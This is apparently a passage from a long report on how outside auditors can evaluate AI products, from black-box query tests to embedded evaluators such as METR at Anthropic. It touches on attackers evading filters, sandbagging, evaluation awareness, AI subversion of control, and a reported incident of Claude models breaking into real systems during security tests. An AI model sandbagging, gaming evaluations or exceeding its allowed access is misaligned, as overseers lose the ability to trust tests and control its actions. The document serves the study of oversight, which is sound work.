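Asking a million questions would give a very precise estimate of the 1%, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both predict exactly that figure. Statisticians call this an identification problem, which even unlimited data of the same kind would not solve.

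The two cases come apart when the filter gets worse:

| | h = 1%, no filter | h = 50%, filter blocks 98% |
|---|---|---|
| During the audit | 1% | 1% |
| The filter's success drops to 90% | 1% | 5% |
| The filter stops working | 1% | 50% |

An attacker may find a wording or language that the filter doesn't recognise, or the company may sell the same model to a customer who doesn't use the filter. The 98% is an average over the auditor's questions, but someone who wants a harmful answer will look for the questions where the filter does badly.

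If the auditor could switch the filter off, ten questions would be enough to tell these two models apart. The model with h = 50% would give at least two harmful answers in 98.9% of these tests, and the model with h = 1% would do so in 0.4%. The auditor could then calculate b from the rates with and without the filter. Running the filter by itself on a collection of harmful answers would also give an estimate of b, and would show which kinds of answer get through.

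If a product shows a standard notice whenever it blocks an answer, an outsider can put bounds on the model's own rate of harmful answers. Suppose the product shows the notice for 49% of the questions and a harmful answer for 1%. The model's own rate is then between 1% and 50%, depending on how many of the blocked answers would have been harmful, and that range is too wide to be of much use.

### One model under two names

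Anthropic sells the same underlying model as two products, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If Fable fails to help with a hacking task, an auditor therefore can't infer that the model lacks the ability. An auditor with access to both products could give them the same task and attribute most of the difference to the safeguards, without looking inside the model.

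The safeguards sometimes pass a query to another model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. The share could be far above 5% for an auditor who studies dangerous abilities, because most of that auditor's questions are about the topics that trigger the safeguards. Many of the answers would then reflect the abilities of Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.

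This arrangement seems to have confused users too. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that many users thought in July that Fable 5 had become less capable. An outside benchmarking company found within a day that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. So outsiders can sometimes work out which part is responsible, although it probably helped that Anthropic had announced the fallback at launch.

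For the next version, Anthropic published results for both products. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that reacted to unrelated tasks, and adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. An outside auditor could have found the same attacks and reported a weakness in the wrong model. The report would still have been correct about the product, since the attacks would have worked for a user who tried them.

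### Who was responsible for wrong answers about voting

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products with questions that voters often type into Google. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or factually wrong. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was outdated or wrong, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

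Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the programming interface that developers use to build Claude into their own software. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web. NPR reported both statements in November 2026, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*.

Anthropic's objection is plausible. The company's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes several protections that depend on how people reach the model. On Claude.ai, its chat product, every conversation includes instructions on political neutrality, and people who ask about voting see a banner that directs them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Claude can search the web only when search is enabled. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, respectively.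 Without search, a model relies on what it learned in training, so its answers can be outdated.

But if missing safeguards had caused most of the errors, Claude should have done clearly better on the web. The nonprofit's reply is therefore good evidence against that explanation, though its strength depends on how many answers the nonprofit compared and what it counted as comparable. The banner would not have changed the score in either place, because it appears beside the answer and doesn't correct it, but it could still keep a voter from acting on a wrong date. Anthropic's search figures measure only whether a search took place, not whether the answers were right.

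Some safeguards may well have been off without causing the errors. To find out, someone would have to ask the same questions on the same day with search on and off, and with and without the Claude.ai instructions. An outsider could do much of this, but only Anthropic can be sure of reproducing its own product exactly.

An older comparison is more consistent with Anthropic's position. In 2024, Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* found that the web versions of Claude and ChatGPT sometimes answered voting questions more accurately than the programming interfaces had in January. When asked where to vote in one postcode, ChatGPT's web version named a specific government website. The programming interface had suggested vote.org, which the experts marked as inaccurate because it isn't an official source. However, the two tests were run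 at different times, so a model update could explain the difference as easily as the interface could, and the later test put only six questions to each chatbot.

### How far the two routes differ

Auditors often use the programming interface because it makes large tests easier to run. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a paper on health advice, points out that researchers often treat results from either the chat product or the programming interface as if they applied to both. More careful comparisons suggest this is a mistake.

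Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, asked seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions through both the API and the chatbot interface. They opened a fresh browser for every question, turned off memory, and turned off search and other tools where the product allowed it. They submitted each question to both interfaces within seconds, so that an update between tests could not explain the results, and repeated each question five times.

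Across nine benchmarks, scores averaged 3.4 percentage points lower in the chat products than through the programming interface. GPT 5.4 scored 4.6 points lower, a gap about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both ran through the programming interface. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 scored higher than GPT 5.3 through the programming interface (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat product (90.8% to 93.9%).

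The largest gap was in a test of flattery. The researchers took posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, and paired each with a version that reversed who was at fault. A model that sides with the writer in both versions is probably agreeing with whoever is asking. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer both times 28.4 percentage points more often in the chat product than through the programming interface. An auditor who tested only the programming interface would have badly underestimated flattery in the chat product.

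Wang and colleagues then tried to make the programming interface behave like the chat product. For five of the systems, they added publicly circulating versions of the companies' hidden instructions. The answers became less consistent between runs, much like those of the chat products, but the average size of the accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures ignore the direction of each gap, so they are larger than the 3.4.) Changing the sampling settings did not significantly affect accuracy in any of eight trials, and changing how long the model reasoned made a difference in only one of eight.

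Some other hidden part, such as a router or a filter, may cause the gap. But the circulated instructions may also have been out of date or incomplete, and Wang and colleagues couldn't verify that a product and its programming interface ran exactly the same version of a model. Their experiment shows that the two routes differ and rules out some simple explanations, which is about as much as an outsider can do.

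An auditor also cannot correct for the gap by assuming that a model always looks better through the programming interface, or always better in the chat product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users who seem delusional or believe in conspiracies, using another AI model to play the user in 56 conversations of 20 rounds each. With the older GPT-4o, harmful behaviour such as encouraging a delusion was nearly twice as common through the programming interface as in the chat product, and the chat product advised users to seek help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the chat product did somewhat worse than the programming interface. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models both ways and found more hostility in the chat products, although one might expect those to have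 stricter safeguards.

These studies support Anthropic's general point that results from one route may not hold for the other, but they don't show that Claude's voting answers would have been better on the web. Wang and colleagues found lower scores on the web, though they had turned off Claude's search, the part most likely to matter for a question about a deadline.

### Which model is behind the name

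The model itself can change while its name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the programming interface with those from an earlier benchmark that had used the same 14 opening prompts in August. In August, harmful behaviours were roughly ten times as common as helpful ones. In October, helpful behaviours were more common by a similar factor. The choice of questions explained much of the dispute over ChatGPT's prime numbers, but it can't explain this reversal because the opening prompts were the same. With only 14 conversations the exact ratios are uncertain, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be chance. The endpoint (the address to which a program sends its requests) was called "gpt-5-chat-latest", so auditors could at least tell from the name that OpenAI may update the model behind it.

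A company that runs someone else's model can save money by replacing it with a smaller model or with a compressed copy that stores the weights less precisely. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin treat detecting such changes as a statistical problem. The auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. Even two sets of answers from the same model won't match word for word, so the test has to compare the sets as a whole.

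One such comparison uses three averages. Let A be the average similarity between two answers from the service, B the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, and C the average similarity between one answer from each. The distance between the two sets of answers is A + B − 2C. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If A and B are 0.6 but C is only 0.5, the distance is 0.2. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, that is evidence that the service is running something different from the trusted copy.

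The best test that Gao and colleagues tried had a median detection rate of 77% across various kinds of change, using about ten answers per prompt. They applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Providers could have caused these differences by compressing the model or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI-written text), so the results don't prove cheating. The test doesn't show which change took place or whether it made the answers worse.

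In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues reviewed methods of this kind and found that text-only tests have trouble detecting subtle changes and models replaced for only some requests. Partial replacement is hard to detect because, by the formula above, replacing the model for a share s of requests reduces the distance to s² times its value for a complete replacement. If the provider replaces the model for one request in ten, the distance falls to a hundredth of that value, and the auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many answers. Comparing word probabilities works better, but many services don't reveal them. Cai and colleagues also discuss secure hardware that could certify which model had run, but this would need the provider's cooperation.

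*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies two methods to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer access to well-known models. Fingerprinting compares a service's answers with the typical answers of known models to identify which one it is probably using. The study also ran Gao and colleagues' test on three of the services, and the results broadly agreed with the fingerprinting. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, for example, differed detectably from OpenAI's on both mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, since the result covers only the questions in the sample.

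All these comparisons need a trusted reference. For Llama, an auditor can run Meta's published weights. For a closed model such as GPT-5, the best available reference is the developer's official service, so the test can expose a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer. A regulator could still use the test to help detect the lender who switches models after an audit, by keeping the answers collected during the audit and comparing them with new ones later. The comparison would also flag harmless updates, so someone would have to find out what had changed.

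### Ability or memory

An auditor also can't separate what a model can work out from what it remembers. If a benchmark's questions and answers appeared in the training data, a problem known as contamination, the model may recall the answers. Suppose it has memorised a share m of the questions and can solve a share a of the others. Its score is then m + (1 − m) × a, and, as with the filter, one number can't determine both unknowns. A score of 80% could come from a model that has memorised nothing and can solve 80% of the questions, or from one that has memorised 60% of them and can solve half of the rest. The second model would score only 50% on new questions.

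Casper and colleagues say that access to a model's training data can help avoid problems such as contamination. Auditors without that access usually write new questions. Zhang and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), with problems designed to match a popular public set. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while many leading models showed little sign of a drop. So contamination can inflate a score, but an auditor shouldn't assume that every high score on a public test is mostly memorization.

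New questions may be slightly harder than the old ones, which would look like memorisation, or slightly easier, which would hide it. They also don't stay new, because an auditor who sends them to a company's product has shown them to the company. Rewording old questions takes less work, but a model that has memorised a solution may still apply it to the reworded question. Even the training data would not show for certain whether a model had memorised a question, since a model doesn't memorise everything it has seen.

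Safety tests have the same weakness. A developer could train a model, deliberately or not, to refuse the 520 public prompts in AdvBench. Its refusals might then be very little evidence of how it would respond to other harmful requests.

### When the whole system is the right thing to test

A wrong registration deadline misleads a voter whether the mistake came from the model or the search tool. To measure how often a product misleads its users, an auditor should test the product as they use it. In the filter example, 1% is then the correct answer, at least for the questions the auditor asked, and a filter that really does block 98% of harmful answers protects users.

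Tests of separate parts can also mislead about the whole. The model alone would look far more dangerous than the filtered product. A model that answers well from memory might do worse once a search tool gives it an outdated page, and testing either part alone would miss that fault. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend tests that are as close as possible to real use. Their example is OpenAI's router, which moves particularly sensitive conversations to models that reason at length. Researchers could not test the router at scale through the programming interface, so tests run through that interface would miss a part designed to protect vulnerable users.

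A product doesn't behave the same way for all its users. In the voting test, 32% of questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English, according to Gardner. Random samples of real use can miss such differences because the relevant conversations are rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai are specifically about elections or voting, so a random sample of 1,000 US conversations would include about five.

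Testing chat products is also slow. Kirgis and colleagues had assistants copy the messages into ChatGPT by hand. Wang and colleagues automated the browser, though they note that a company's terms of service may restrict this. They sent at most 150 queries every three hours, partly to avoid being detected as a bot. At that rate, 1,200 queries a day, an auditor would need nearly seven years to rule out failure rates above one in a million.

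Developers could remove much of this difficulty without sharing the weights. They could offer auditors an API that matches the chat product, record which model wrote each answer and whether a filter changed or blocked it, and let auditors switch off the parts one at a time. Auditors would have to trust those records and switches or find a way to check them.

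## What auditors with deeper access reported

Better logs and switches would show an auditor which part of a product caused an answer, but not how the company trained the model or how it supervises the work the model does for its staff. In 2025 and 2026, a few outside organisations saw some of this. Their reports are case histories, mostly by METR about Anthropic. The companies chose whom to let in, nobody ran a query-only audit of the same questions for comparison, and some of the evidence is secret.

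### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The argument consists of eight claims, some about the models and others about the company. These include claims that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that the company's monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm a misaligned model could do in internal use.

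Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. This was outside-the-box access, since they read about the models but did not look inside them. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. It commented on a draft, and METR's conclusions did not change afterward.

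METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. A model that can't carry out a complicated plan without being caught is not very dangerous, even if it is misaligned. But this reason gets weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic would then have to rely on the safeguards and alignment training, which METR found less convincing. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

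They were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. That limits how much their agreement is worth, for the same reason that a failed red-teaming campaign can be worth little. Suppose a reviewer would agree with the company 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. The reviewer's agreement then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only about 1.4. (These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.)

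The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the clearest case so far of deeper access changing an auditor's mind, and it didn't require access to weights or activations. Outsiders can't verify METR's conclusion because they can't see the examples.

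### What queries could and could not have shown

Queries alone could have tested some of Anthropic's claims much better than others.

| Anthropic's claim | What queries could add |
|---|---|
| The models probably have no strong hidden abilities | Useful evidence, unless the models sandbag |
| Alignment tests make severe unknown misalignment unlikely | An independent repeat of some tests on released models |
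| The training process probably did not cause such misalignment | Very little |
| Controls would probably limit harm from models in internal use | Almost nothing |

METR agreed mainly because of limited capability, which is the kind of thing outside tests measure best. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The evidence included an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

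If METR had relied only on the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because its own tests suggested the model couldn't do such research in key fields, and because there were no public reports of the model automating any of them. Its agreement therefore rested mostly on outside evidence, and access mainly helped it see how weak the internal evidence was.

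Queries are much less useful for finding out how much AI has sped up research within a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. The team held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

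An outsider could have estimated part of this by tracking the scores of released models. But METR also guessed that about 80% of the speed-up was due to AI, and even a guess like that would be hard to make without knowing how much computing power and how many people Anthropic had added.

Through its access, METR also saw how Anthropic had worded its findings for the public. In August the public report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The private version said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Someone who read only the public sentence might reasonably have assumed a lower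 figure, such as 1.3.

The difference matters because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

### Risks that a finished model does not show

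Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. Companies may use a model internally long before they release it, and a misaligned model could use that time to run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere the model runs and how staff respond to a warning. The third reason is evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

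Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, one whose staff work inside the company. The argument is still convincing. It also applies to both black-box and white-box audits, because even an auditor with the final model's weights would not know what an earlier version did or whether anyone was watching.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the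 set in August while collecting material for METR.

A query-only auditor might have shown that a Claude model was capable of such an attack, but not that one had already happened. METR didn't find the incident either. Anthropic's staff found it because an outsider's request led them to go back to the records. Prompting such reviews may be an important benefit of outside access, though one case can't show how often this happens.

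Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four out of four is weak evidence that the search is accurate. A search that catches 47% of incidents would catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴), and Anthropic already knew about these four. Full access to the records removes the problem of sampling, but reviewers can still fail to recognise incidents.

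Apollo Research has tried to turn its argument into something an auditor can check. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
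- The model never attempted it in internal use.
- Monitors would detect reasoning about it.

An auditor who can only query the model can directly investigate the claim about tests, but can directly investigate the claim about reasoning only if the developer shows the reasoning in full. Investigating the other two claims requires records that only the developer has.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

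On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero (2026) points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that it can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic previously had a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had started work under older terms. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

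A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) details one of these agreements, which covers the same four topics as the claims above.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
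| Duration | Ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | No veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. The agreements may still satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies made a more general promise to work with independent evaluators.

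An agreed scope suits an auditor who wants to check a particular claim, but not one who doesn't yet know what to look for, which is the situation where auditors of planted behaviours did worst. An employee who notices something odd can ask a colleague or open another log, whereas an evaluator with a fixed scope may first have to negotiate for more access. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a warning published after a model's release comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

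OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. For its November assessment, METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Without that disclosure, readers would probably have trusted the published evidence too much.

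Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, which sounds broad. The work began in August, before the October announcement, so later reports may face stricter limits.

### Access without handing over the weights

Companies object to deeper access because it creates more ways for secrets to leak. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any safeguards, and a competitor who learns how a company trains its models can catch up faster. Both worries are reasonable, but a measure that protects the weights may do little to protect the training methods, and vice versa.

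Casper and colleagues proposed combining technical, physical and legal safeguards. With a research interface, the auditor sends code to the developer's servers, for example to train a probe or fine-tune a copy of the model. The weights stay on those servers, and the auditor gets back only the results. In a secure room, the auditor works on the developer's own machines and can't take files away, much as METR's team works on Anthropic's equipment. Legal duties, such as confidentiality agreements, let the developer sue an auditor who reveals what they saw. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how remote evaluations can go beyond queries, and stress that the safeguards have to protect evaluators as well as the developer's data.

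A research interface can protect a model's weights very well by limiting how much data it returns, because the weights are so large. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up a terabyte. If the interface returns at most 10 megabytes of results a day, copying them out would take more than 270 years. The limit also restricts the auditor. If one layer produces 8,000 numbers for each word-piece, its raw activations for 3,000 transcripts of 1,000 word-pieces each come to about 48 gigabytes, so the auditor would have to run the probe on the developer's servers and take away only the scores.

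None of these measures, including limits on file transfers, can stop an evaluator from remembering a training method after reading one paragraph about it. Anthropic seems to have worried about this in November, since it described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Only legal duties, careful choice of evaluators and redaction address this worry, and redaction also keeps information from the public.

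Auditors also need to keep some material confidential, such as test questions that a developer could train on. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that access arrangements have to protect both sides. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (August 2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to address this kind of problem. In principle, such an environment can run the auditor's questions on the developer's model without letting either party look inside, and release only the agreed results.

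A double-blind test could solve the problem of leaked test questions, but it can still be a black-box test that gives the auditor no deeper view of the model.

### From access to evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) describes the remaining problem, since an evaluator can have the necessary access and still not know how to measure the property in question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has run ahead of the science. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make safety claims that can be cleanly tested. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught it to do well on such benchmarks. Deeper access lets auditors try more techniques, but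 the mixed record of white-box tools suggests that it doesn't solve the measurement problem.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what any evaluation measured and what claims that supports. METR's estimate that progress had doubled came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. The estimate therefore supports a claim about well-specified tasks, which is how METR worded it. It does not show that Anthropic's researchers now get twice as much done, because much of research is not well specified.

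Evaluators disagree about how much the public needs to see. Apollo Research has argued that a third party can review sensitive details of a training run and report only its conclusion, making the developer's claims more credible without revealing secrets. Cotra thinks nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgement. Apollo's approach seems fine for a simple factual question, such as whether a company trained on a model's written reasoning, because two competent reviewers would probably give the same answer.

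METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence behind its November findings had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Outside experts would be most useful in cases like this, but they can't see the evidence.

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They include Casper and Ho, whose papers put different weight on deeper access, and Narayanan, who reanalysed the prime-number test. The signatories ask companies to use several independent evaluators, give them the access of highly privileged employees, let them speak directly to the board, and protect them from retaliation. They also ask companies to make any redactions within a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such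 as intellectual property, security and privacy.

OpenAI's scoped agreements don't meet the letter's condition on access. Anthropic's redactions are harder to judge, because the letter allows some protection of intellectual property and outsiders can't check whether the removed evidence needed it. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which compete for this kind of work, so they have a stake in the letter's conditions, although several of those conditions bind evaluators as well as companies.

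The letter gives less detail on whether anyone has to act on what evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. METR had two and a half full-time staff and eleven weeks to understand a whole company's research. Some outside testers have had only days before a release, but eleven weeks is still very little time for this work.

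### Conflicts of interest and honest bias

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

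The point about authority seems the strongest, because it would apply to any evaluator, however independent. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners have legal authority, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle even if nobody pays it. That reason still applies to METR, which took no payment for the November assessment and received only free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis.

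METR's record is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic does. It called one report far from adequate and said that it would probably have rejected another's conclusion based on the evidence in the report. It published the harsher of these judgements while Anthropic held a veto. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about risk each time. The facts may well have justified that agreement, but outside readers can't tell how much they explain it.

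An auditor with no conflict of interest can still bias a result through its choice of analysis. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress shows how much that choice can matter. METR's main estimate was that scores on the capabilities index were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

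Conflicts of interest and honest bias need different remedies. Independent funding, disclosure of ties and protection from retaliation reduce conflicts of interest, but an independent evaluator can still choose a poor measure. Publishing the alternative analyses, as METR did, exposes honest bias but doesn't show whether anyone had a motive. Social ties make the two problems harder to separate, since people who share an office and a circle of friends may also come to share assumptions about which risks matter and what counts as evidence. An evaluator could then sincerely lean towards the company's view, without trying to secure another invitation.

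Several evaluators with different backgrounds would help with both problems, but at present many of the assessments involve the same organisation, METR. It is embedded at Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR can therefore compare these companies as no other outsider can, but a blind spot in its methods could affect what the public knows about all four.
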